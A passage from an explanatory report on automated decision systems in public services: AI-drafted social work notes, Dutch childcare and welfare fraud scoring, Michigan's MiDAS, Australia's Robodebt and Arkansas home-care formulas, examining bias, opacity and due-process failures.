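Some social workers, including many in Britain, now record their conversations and use software to draft their case notes. One program transcribes the recording, and a language model summarizes the transcript for the worker to correct. This can save hours of typing, and a full transcript may preserve details that a tired worker would forget. But the transcription program can get a word wrong, and the language model can leave out something important or add something nobody said.

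Suppose a mother says, "I haven't had a drink since March," and the draft says that she has been drinking since March. The worker will probably notice the error if she reads the draft that afternoon. If she reads it a week later, after 20 other visits, the sentence may seem familiar enough to approve. An omission is harder to catch. If the draft leaves out a child's remark about being afraid of an uncle, nothing on the page looks wrong, and the worker has to remember the remark without a prompt.

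Once she approves the note, it becomes a source record. A supervisor who doubts a high risk score may open the file, read that the mother has been drinking since March, and conclude that the score was right, even though the note contains a transcription error. A hospital record or a teacher's attendance register would be a better check, because someone else wrote it for another purpose and is unlikely to have made the same mistake.

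AI-written notes can also make errors harder to notice. In Washington, conflicts between ratings and notes were visible because workers had completed the two separately. If software drafts the note and fills in the rating form from the same faulty summary, the two will agree, but their agreement will be weak evidence that either describes the family accurately. If the software reads old files before it drafts a new note, it may also repeat an old error, and a later reader may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

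The recording is stronger evidence than the summary because a supervisor can hear what the mother said. Privacy is a good reason not to keep recordings of family visits forever, but if the agency deletes a recording as soon as the worker approves the note, nobody can use it to settle a later dispute about a score.

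## The Netherlands: benefit fraud scores in the childcare scandal, Rotterdam and Amsterdam

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the checks themselves often harmed families. A mistaken risk score should cause an honest family little more than a delay, because a benefits official can ask for a childcare contract or a bank statement to see whether the claim is right. Such a check is usually more conclusive than a screener's judgment of whether a child is in danger. Since the scandal, Rotterdam and Amsterdam have let outsiders examine the models they built to score people on welfare.

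### How the tax authority selected childcare claims

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs, up to 96 percent for families on low incomes. The tax authority pays it in advance, usually before anyone can check the claim, and works out the final amount after the year ends. Families who received too much have to pay back the excess. In 2013, the authority began using a "risk classification model", which it said would catch mistakes before large debts built up.

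*Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), by the national data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains how the model worked. The model compared each new or changed claim with past examples of correct and incorrect ones. It gave points for several dozen inputs, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider, and turned the total into a score between 0 and 1. Claims with low scores went through automatically, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One employee told the regulator that officials received the 100 highest-scoring claims. The benefits office said that in principle it reviewed every claim above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring claims below that.

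The reviewing official could not see which inputs had raised a score. The tax authority confirmed in writing that the official did not know why the system had selected a case. She could hold back the decision, which delayed payment, and ask the family for documents. If the documents satisfied her, the family received its money, including any arrears.

An official who didn't know the reasons for a score could check the claim but not the score. Suppose the database still has a family's old address, 80 kilometers from the nursery. If the official knew that this distance had raised the score, she could find the error by checking the new address. If she knew only that the score was high, she would have to go through the whole claim, and she might mistake an unsigned page in the contract for the reason behind the score.

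Parents knew even less. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authority asked them for more evidence but often did not answer when they asked what was missing or wrong.

### An input the reviewers could not see

One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Foreign citizenship raised the score, though not enough to trigger a review by itself. Many foreign parents are entitled to the benefit. Their entitlement depends on their residence permit or, for citizens of other EU countries, on whether they have registered with a Dutch municipality. The model took neither into account, so it raised the scores of parents who had a clear right to the money.

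The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the handling of nationality data, as the technology magazine Computable reported. The regulator did not find enough evidence to call it racial discrimination. Amnesty International calls it racial profiling because it considers nationality part of what defines an ethnic group.

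Reviewing officials saw only the claims that the model had selected, so even an official who reviewed many claims from foreign parents could not tell whether the model had selected them unfairly. The regulator had to establish the facts from the model's records. In July 2017, the tax authority told the regulator that nationality played no part in selecting applicants for extra checks. The director of the benefits office withdrew that statement in April 2019, and the regulator obtained eight "scorecards" listing the model's inputs and the points for each.

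The scorecards and training results showed that the model had used citizenship from at least March 2016 until October 2018, when the tax authority removed it because it no longer helped to predict mistakes. The authority said it had used citizenship since 2013, but it had not documented the earlier training, so the regulator could not confirm this. The scorecard for May 2018 gave a missing or unknown nationality the same points as one of the two real answers. A gap in the data could therefore affect a family's score without the reviewing official knowing.

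### Harm from the rules and from suspicion

A high score led to a review, but other rules determined how much a family had to repay for a mistake. The tax authority could reclaim everything the family had received if the childcare contract lacked a signature, or if the family paid its own share late or incompletely. Under this all-or-nothing rule, a family that received €12,000 and paid the nursery €300 too little could owe the full €12,000. The score may have been a good prediction in such a case, since the claim did contain an error, but a family selected at random would have owed just as much for the same error.

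The authority used another automated rule, which did not depend on the risk score, to decide who could repay in installments. If it had labeled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" and refused them a payment plan. Amnesty International, citing the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal, reports that the authority used this threshold only to get through thousands of requests faster. Nobody verified the parents' intent. Low-income families were more likely to exceed the threshold because they had received more money.

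Officials also caused harm by acting on their own suspicions, separately from the model. They could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. They also searched for organized fraud by nationality without using the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that the officials' own summary of the search reported no link between nationality and abuse of the benefit. Staff also ran searches for monthly counts of applicants by nationality. An employee later deleted these searches, citing privacy rules, and only one result survived, in a staff member's own files. The regulator could not establish how often staff had run the searches or what they had done with the results.

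The tax authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods, which gave it a reason to treat mistakes as fraud. This incentive may also have affected the model, which was trained on a growing collection of correct and incorrect claims. If officials recorded unsigned contracts as incorrect claims, the model would have been trained to select families similar to those who forgot to sign.

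The parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the injustice to parents was unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. It is unclear how many of them the model had selected, and Amnesty International does not blame the model for all of the harm.

In *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the national human rights institute, examined whether the tax authority had singled out people of foreign origin. According to the tax publisher Nextens, the study found that parents of foreign origin were eight times as likely to come under suspicion of fraud. The study covered the benefits office's working methods as a whole, so this figure does not measure the effect of the risk score.

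The officials' original argument for the model is still partly sound. They could not check every claim from hundreds of thousands of families, and an early check can prevent a large debt. If they had reclaimed only the €300 in the example, the family might have been better off for being selected.

### Rotterdam: what the model and its data revealed

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank about 30,000 people already receiving welfare, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year. Some had to show bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly looked through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Hundreds of people lost their benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

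In 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published a much closer examination of the model. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain that they needed nearly two years to get the material. The city gave them the computer code, a list of inputs, performance reports and eventually the model itself. It refused to release the training data, but accidentally included them in the source code of some charts. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) notes that the public had waited six years for a full picture of the system.

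The 315 inputs included age, gender, languages and neighborhood, as well as caseworkers' impressions of people, such as comments on their physical appearance. The Netherlands Court of Audit had already warned that one input, fluency in Dutch, could lead to unwanted discrimination.

A list of inputs does not show how much each one affects a score. Unlike Allegheny's model, which used fixed weights, Rotterdam's combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person, so being a parent could raise one person's score more than another's. To measure the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, changed everyone to a man in one and a woman in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. In a similar test, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as people with good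 Dutch.

The model also used missing caseworker comments as information. People with limited Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude," and in a test profile of a migrant worker, the missing comments slightly raised the score. If a caseworker wrote nothing about a man's attitude because they had no language in common, the blank field could raise his score. He could correct a wrong address with a document, but he would have had no obvious way to challenge a blank field or an opinion about his appearance.

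Age was the most important input, and younger people received higher scores. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880, so the model had learned to give young people higher scores from very few examples. Another input recorded each person's language as a number. Many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand, and they were overrepresented in the high-risk group.

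The code also contained a test for whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had never used the test. An official description could have truthfully mentioned the test and still given readers false confidence.

Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the model 50 percent more accurate than random selection. In a random sample of recipients, about 21 percent had broken some rule. If "50 percent more accurate" means that the model found 50 percent more rule-breakers, about 315 of the 1,000 people selected each year would have broken a rule, compared with 210 under random selection. The other 685 would have gone through an investigation despite having broken no rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the journalists, called the model's performance "essentially random guessing."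 That seems a little harsh if the 50 percent figure is right, but the gain was small for such an intrusive system.

Braun and colleagues could not test whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others, because they did not know which people in the data had broken the rules. A group may score higher because its members break the rules more often, or because past investigators looked at them more closely. The data also had no names, so nobody could compare a person's inputs with her welfare file. The examination found faults that affected thousands of scores, but it could not have found an error in one recipient's record, such as the wrong number of children.

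Rotterdam accepted the findings of bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021. According to a Pulitzer Center copy of the WIRED story, outside auditors had criticized the city because people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

Rotterdam still defended the model's purpose. Dutch law requires people on welfare to report changes in their finances and living situation, and the city argued that the longer a change goes unnoticed, the more recipients may have to repay. Random checks could also find such changes without making young people or people with poor Dutch more likely to be visited, but they would find fewer if the city's accuracy figure is right.

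### Amsterdam: a model designed to be fair

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model for screening new welfare applications that it began designing in 2019. Caseworkers screen each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who find no wrongdoing more than half the time. The city hoped a model could do the first screening better, so that fewer people would be investigated and more investigations would find a real problem. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

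Smart Check used only 15 inputs, such as a person's assets, earlier benefit applications and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postal codes that could stand in for them. They chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. An application with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could still clear it.

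The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age. But in March 2022 the Participation Council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

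The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which show how much the verdict depends on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
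|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who did not need investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, because flags on them were more likely to be wrong. If one group really has more problem applications than another, an imperfect model generally cannot be equal on all of these measures. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

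To reduce the gap, the city's data scientists changed how much weight each past investigation had in training. They gave less weight to cases in which a person with a non-Western nationality had a real problem and more weight to cases in which such a person had none, and did the opposite for people with Western nationalities. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. However, it became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

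### What happened in live use

From June to August 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and the results were much worse. It sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and it was hardly better at choosing applications with a real problem. The bias also reversed:

| Who made the selection | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
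| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, past applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Adjusted model, past applications | Almost no difference | Men |
| Adjusted model, live applications | Dutch | Women |

Lighthouse Reports convincingly attributes the extra investigations to the training data, in which more than half of the cases had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The model therefore overestimated how many people needed investigating, and the threshold of 0.56 was too low. Raising it would have reduced investigations. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. In the live pilot, women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. With so few applications, some of that difference could be chance, and neither published account gives a margin of error.

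The two accounts disagree about how the city compared the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center story says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so a direct comparison was no longer possible. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city was comparing the model's live results with caseworkers' earlier results, and the applicants may have been different.

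In Amsterdam, "wrongly flagged" meant that an investigator later decided the application had not needed investigating, and the city admitted that such labels were open to interpretation. In Allegheny, by contrast, recomputing a score could show that the original was wrong. An Amsterdam applicant could be "wrongly flagged" even if every input matched her file. The published tests did not compare the inputs with the files, so they would not have revealed a wrong figure for her assets.

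The city disclosed the model's code but could not legally release data on individual applicants, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. This protected privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures. When the city reran its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results, although the main findings were the same. Stored copies of the original data and test runs would have made the audit more reliable.

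### Why Amsterdam stopped

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias." The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months to improve it, but acknowledged that the team could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate. By then, the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

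Supporters of the model point out that stopping it did not remove the bias. The city went back to caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found that their selections were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that returning to caseworkers was also a choice. Jiahao Chen, an AI consultant, asked why people should hold a model to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Without the project, the city might never have measured that bias.

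Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, thought no adjustment could make the model acceptable. A model that treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally overall could still be unfair to groups such as migrant women, and he doubted that officials should judge people by patterns in other people's past behavior. He suggested building a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls", which would make mistakes harder to correct.

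One result of the pilot strongly supports the critics. A model that had passed its tests on past applications became biased in a different direction within three months of live use, and the city found out only because it kept measuring. The caseworkers who resumed the work have not been scrutinised in the same way. As of 2025, the city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times.

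Amsterdam has ruled out using AI again to evaluate welfare applicants, but other Dutch agencies continue to profile people. *Principes voor profilering*, a critical 2026 report on data-driven profiling by the government, says the practice is growing. It cites the childcare scandal and more recent checks for student grant fraud as evidence of the risk of discrimination.

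## Michigan and Australia: automated accusations and debts that no one checked against the records

In the Dutch childcare system, an official looked at a high-scoring claim before the tax authority held back money. Michigan's unemployment agency and Australia's welfare agency automated that step too. Their programs compared two sets of records and issued a finding that a person had committed fraud or owed a debt, rather than ranking people for someone to investigate. Both agencies also took the shortcut of assuming that a person's total earnings over several months were spread evenly across that period.

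### From a wage mismatch to a fraud finding

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old computer system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency also wanted to save money by eliminating more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff.

People claim unemployment benefits week by week, and pay from a job can reduce or cancel the benefit for that week. The wage records the agency used to check claims often gave only quarterly totals. A quarterly total can suggest that someone worked while claiming benefits, but it cannot show which weeks they worked.

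Five claimants later sued over the system. In a 2020 ruling in that case, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set out what happened after the program found a mismatch:

1. The program sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer if she used the agency's website and 14 if she used paper.
2. If she did not answer in time, the program recorded that she had knowingly misled the agency to get benefits. If she did answer, certain multiple-choice options led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
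3. The program issued the finding, usually at night, and sent notices demanding the benefits back with a penalty of two to four times the amount.
4. If she did not appeal within 30 days, the program demanded payment with interest. It then had her tax refunds intercepted, and if these did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

Fraud requires intent, and the court found that MiDAS had no means of determining it. The program treated a failure to answer the questionnaire as evidence of intent. The questionnaire did not warn people that a missing answer would count as fraud and, unlike older versions, it left out the facts behind the suspicion. One of the notices that followed explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the claimant, but not why it thought the claimant had lied.

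Many people never saw these messages. Some had moved, and others had stopped checking their online accounts because they no longer claimed benefits. One plaintiff had answered three paper questionnaires in September 2012, before MiDAS existed. In December 2014 an employee typed his answers into MiDAS, which closed his cases with findings of fraud about four hours later.

### A quarter's pay spread over 13 weeks

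Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015) describes the hearing of an information technology worker it calls Sue. She started a job on February 14, 2014, but the state's records showed her earning wages from the beginning of January, so the agency accused her of illegally taking about $2,200 in benefits and added $9,000 in penalties. Her lawyer, David Blanchard, found that the program had spread her first-quarter pay evenly over all 13 weeks.

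Suppose she earned $6,500 between February 14 and the end of March (the real amount is not public). Spread over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, including the six weeks before she had the job. Anyone who compared the result with her start date would have seen the mistake. Blanchard gave the judge a spreadsheet making this comparison, and her employer's representative confirmed that the firm had no record of her working earlier. The judge dismissed the fraud claim.

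Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs in the federal case, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. The agency claimed $4,706 in benefits and $18,824 in penalties. Identical pay for 13 weeks is possible, but on seeing it someone should at least have asked the employer for the weekly figures. The repeated figure does not prove that Cole reported her wages correctly, and she later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy.

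Recomputing the figure from the same quarterly record would have produced $733.45 again. The agency needed a more detailed record, such as the employer's payroll. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended spreading wages only when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible information about her earnings.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights* later barred states from establishing an overpayment from a quarterly wage total alone when neither the employer nor the worker responds. A state also may not confirm a match by checking it against another database. It may spread wages over a pay period of up to a month, but only after trying to get weekly figures from the employer and the worker, and it must give the worker a chance to dispute the result.

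Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that state records obtained by the *Detroit Free Press* pointed to a major fault in importing data, so MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. When a query failed in Allegheny County, a screener could still find the missing history in the file, but Michigan's fully automated cases didn't require anyone to open the file.

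### What the state found when staff reviewed the cases

The state reviewed the fraud findings several times. It began the first review because appeals had overwhelmed the hearing system. In August 2015 the agency took back 8,500 cases that were waiting for a judge and asked its own staff to review them. FOX 17 (2015) reported that staff had confirmed fraud in 582 of the first 7,328 cases they reviewed.

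A larger review followed in 2016, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had been wrong 93 percent of the time. People still often quote that figure, but it covers only part of the cases. It is based on 20,965 reversals among 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the final results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

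| Review | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Cases withdrawn from the hearing system, 2015 | 7,328 | 92% |
| First part of the wider review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final result, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final result, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The last two rows cover people who had not appealed. Together they imply that the state withdrew about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70 percent. Charette writes of more than 34,000 wrongly accused individuals, but that is roughly the number of reversed computer-only cases, and one person could have several.

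People whose fraud findings were reversed could still owe money. According to the Talent Investment Agency, most of them had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, conceded that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake. The agency had charged her $9,355 for the overpayment and $22,702 in penalties. Although the mismatch was real, if she was telling the truth she should not have been charged the penalties, which made up most of her bill.

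The state's data cannot establish that involving a person cut the error rate from 85 to 44 percent. Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, and the cases they received may have contained stronger evidence from the start. The comparison also reveals little about what the investigators did. Staff who decided a case used the same decision rules as the program, so an employee who followed them would also have found fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered.

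Michelle Davison's case shows how little human involvement could add. Employees' names appear beside almost every step in her file. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address in Flint where she testified that she no longer lived, and the post office returned a later notice as undeliverable. She phoned in December 2014 to give a new address, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire, and in January 2015 it issued another fraud finding. She won a late appeal in 2017.

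An interim report gives better evidence of what staff had failed to catch. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons:

| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
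|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Relevant information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| A judge had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Without the reversals for averaging, the rate would have been about 13 percent instead of 47.5 percent. This estimate is rough because some of those cases may have had other faults, but it suggests that the largest problem was a rule that both staff and software used. An investigator who accepted the averaged wages as fact could read the rest of the file carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

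Some people whose cases the agency reversed may have committed fraud. The agency withdrew findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and it often had trouble getting one. The reversal rates therefore measure how many accusations lacked enough support, not how many people were innocent. It is fair to judge the agency by that standard because it had imposed penalties of up to four times the debt.

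Charette mentions another program that staff rarely corrected, which the U.S. Veterans Administration used to rate disabilities. It awarded significantly more than human raters would have approved, yet staff overrode only 2 percent of its 1.4 million ratings. The veterans had no reason to complain about mistakes in their favor, whereas the mistakes in Michigan cost people thousands of dollars, and they could complain only if they found out in time.

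### Who noticed, and how long it took

The agency's consultants, CSG, had recommended that the program suggest a decision and an examiner review it. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, much as Allegheny County requires a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk report. The agency chose full automation instead. The proposed review might not have helped much, since CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because of the effect on claimants. Examiners under that pressure would have had good reason to agree with the program, since they needed permission only to disagree.

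Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. A later ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes his testimony but does not make clear which director he had warned.

Charette reports that the number of people suspected of fraud grew fivefold soon after the launch, and the agency's income from fines and recovered benefits rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. The agency presented the results as a success, but the increase in suspected fraud could have meant either that the old system had missed a great deal of fraud or that the new one was finding fraud where there was none. Staff could have found out which by phoning the employers in a few hundred randomly chosen cases.

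Staff eventually told the director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, so she had the automatic fraud findings turned off around August 2015. But when a federal official warned her the next month that a computer program was not allowed to decide whether someone committed fraud, she replied that the agency had found no such limit in the regulations. In October, the U.S. Department of Labor reminded every state in *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights* (2015) that agency staff must make these decisions, because they involve judging a person's credibility and intent. In November, the department formally found that Michigan had broken federal rules.

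The state's Auditor General published an audit of MiDAS in February 2016. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges had upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings that people appealed. They had reversed, dismissed, changed or sent back the other 92 percent, so not all of those claimants had been cleared. The agency won only 21 percent of appeals that did not involve fraud. The backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The audit also found that the program had approved and paid benefits, then rejected its own approvals and charged people with misrepresentation.

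A second audit that April concluded that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The lack of explanation made errors harder to correct, because a claimant told only that she had "misled" the agency would not have known that she needed to prove her start date. Sue's lawyer found the fault by working out how the program had calculated her wages, just as people in Arkansas and Idaho found errors in home-care formulas once they could see them.

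Claimants struggled even to reach someone who could look at their case. Those who phoned the collections department with questions about a fraud finding had to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers. The collections manager testified that she had no power to stop collection.

### What the courts decided

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled an earlier federal lawsuit in early 2017. According to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency agreed to collect wage records that show which week the pay belongs to, send fraud findings by mail as well as email, and wait for the outcome of an appeal before collecting money. The change to wage records dealt most directly with the averaging error. The state later passed a law against fraud findings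 based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. By August 2017, it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Refunds did not compensate people for bankruptcies or lost homes. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court decided *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a case brought by three other claimants. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports that the court ruled four to three that about 40,000 workers could sue the state. The court held for the first time that people can collect damages for violations of their due process rights under the state constitution if the law gives them no other remedy.

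In the federal case, however, the two agency supervisors who were still defendants, Geskey and Moffet-Massey, won on appeal. Chief Judge Sutton wrote the appeals court's 2023 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. By then the lower court had refused to let the plaintiffs represent a larger group, and the remaining claims concerned people to whom the state had offered several protections before taking anything from them. The plaintiffs had not shown that these procedures violated clearly established law, which they needed to do to hold the officials personally liable. The ruling does not contradict the state's own reviews, because a procedure can produce mostly unsupported accusations without violating clearly established law.

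The federal case also showed how a system's log can be used to check claims of human oversight. MiDAS recorded who had moved a case from one stage to the next, and used the word "batch" when the program had done it. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the log showed "batch" beside the decisive steps, which had taken place within seconds of each other, between eight in the evening and one in the morning. Such a log can show that nobody had time to read a file, although an employee's name in it does not prove that the employee read the file.

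### Robodebt: a year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, pays benefits every fortnight, and recipients report their earnings for each fortnight. From 2016 it used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to compare those reports with tax office income records, which often covered a whole year. When the reports and records did not match and the recipient did not supply details, the system spread the recorded income evenly over the period it covered, a method called income averaging.

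Suppose a woman works from July to December and earns A$26,000, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no earnings for those months.

| | Real earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| July to December, working | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| January to June, on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |

The yearly total is right, but she now appears to have hidden A$13,000 while she was on benefits. Under a simplified benefit rule, she receives A$600 a fortnight and loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. Earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce each payment by A$450, so over 13 fortnights the system would calculate a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

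Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year. But people who claim benefits for part of a year usually do so because their income has changed, so the method was least reliable for the people it was applied to. Some mismatches were genuine, and a yearly total was a reasonable way to choose whose earnings to check, but it could not replace checking them.

Before Robodebt, Centrelink treated a mismatch more like a lead to investigate, and its staff could ask an employer for payroll records to work out what the person had earned in each fortnight. Under Robodebt, the agency sent the recipient a letter and left her to find the evidence. The woman in the example would need payslips or a letter showing when her job ended, perhaps several years later and from a firm that had closed. If she could not find them, or never received the agency's letter, Centrelink used the average.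 This saved the agency the cost of an inquiry but left the work to the recipient, who lacked Centrelink's legal powers to demand records from employers.

Early in 2018, while the scheme was still running, Charette wrote that Centrelink had sent letters to tens of thousands of people. More than 20 percent of them had received the letter in error or faced a debt much larger than what they owed. The government insisted that the system was working as intended and rejected a parliamentary group's recommendation to halt it.

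In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaged income was not valid, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify, concluded in July 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal." As in Michigan, somebody inside the government had identified the fault without opening any recipient's file. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts to be calculated this way.

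The government had already agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021. Lawyers for the recipients reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence about what officials had known. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

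## Arkansas and Idaho: errors found when the people affected saw the formula

Disabled people in Arkansas and Idaho noticed that their states had cut their home care although their needs had not changed. Like Michigan's claimants, they received notices that did not explain how the computer had calculated the result. Their lawyers obtained the formulas by going to court, and experts then found faults that the agencies had missed.

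Both states pay for this care through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The care lets people who would qualify for a nursing home or another institution live at home instead. The formulas turned an assessment of a person's needs into hours of help or a yearly budget, so a mistake could take away someone's help with eating or washing.

### Arkansas: fixed hours in place of a nurse's judgment

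Before 2016, a nurse assessed each person and recommended up to 56 hours of care a week. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making* describes Bradley Ledgerwood, a small-town alderman with cerebral palsy who received the full 56 hours and whose parents cared for him.

In January 2016, Arkansas merged two programs and began setting hours with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, federal officials approved the merged program on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. State officials argued that the old system had allowed favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

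A nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire. The formula used about 60 of the answers to sort each person into a group, following them like the branches of a flowchart. Everyone in a group received the same number of hours, which the state had chosen. Most people could now get no more than five hours a day (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019, *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report*).

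The nurses could no longer add hours for someone who needed them, but they still had to judge how to answer each question. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, found that some people lost dozens of hours a month if they scored a 3 instead of a 4 on one of a handful of questions. He said that when clients asked about a cut, nurses told them, "It's not me; it's the computer."

The formula cut care hours for 47 percent of participants, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). State officials said many others had gained hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017) reports that seven people who later sued had lost an average of 43 percent of their care, although their conditions had not improved. They went without meals, risked falls and sat in their own waste.

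### A recalculation in court

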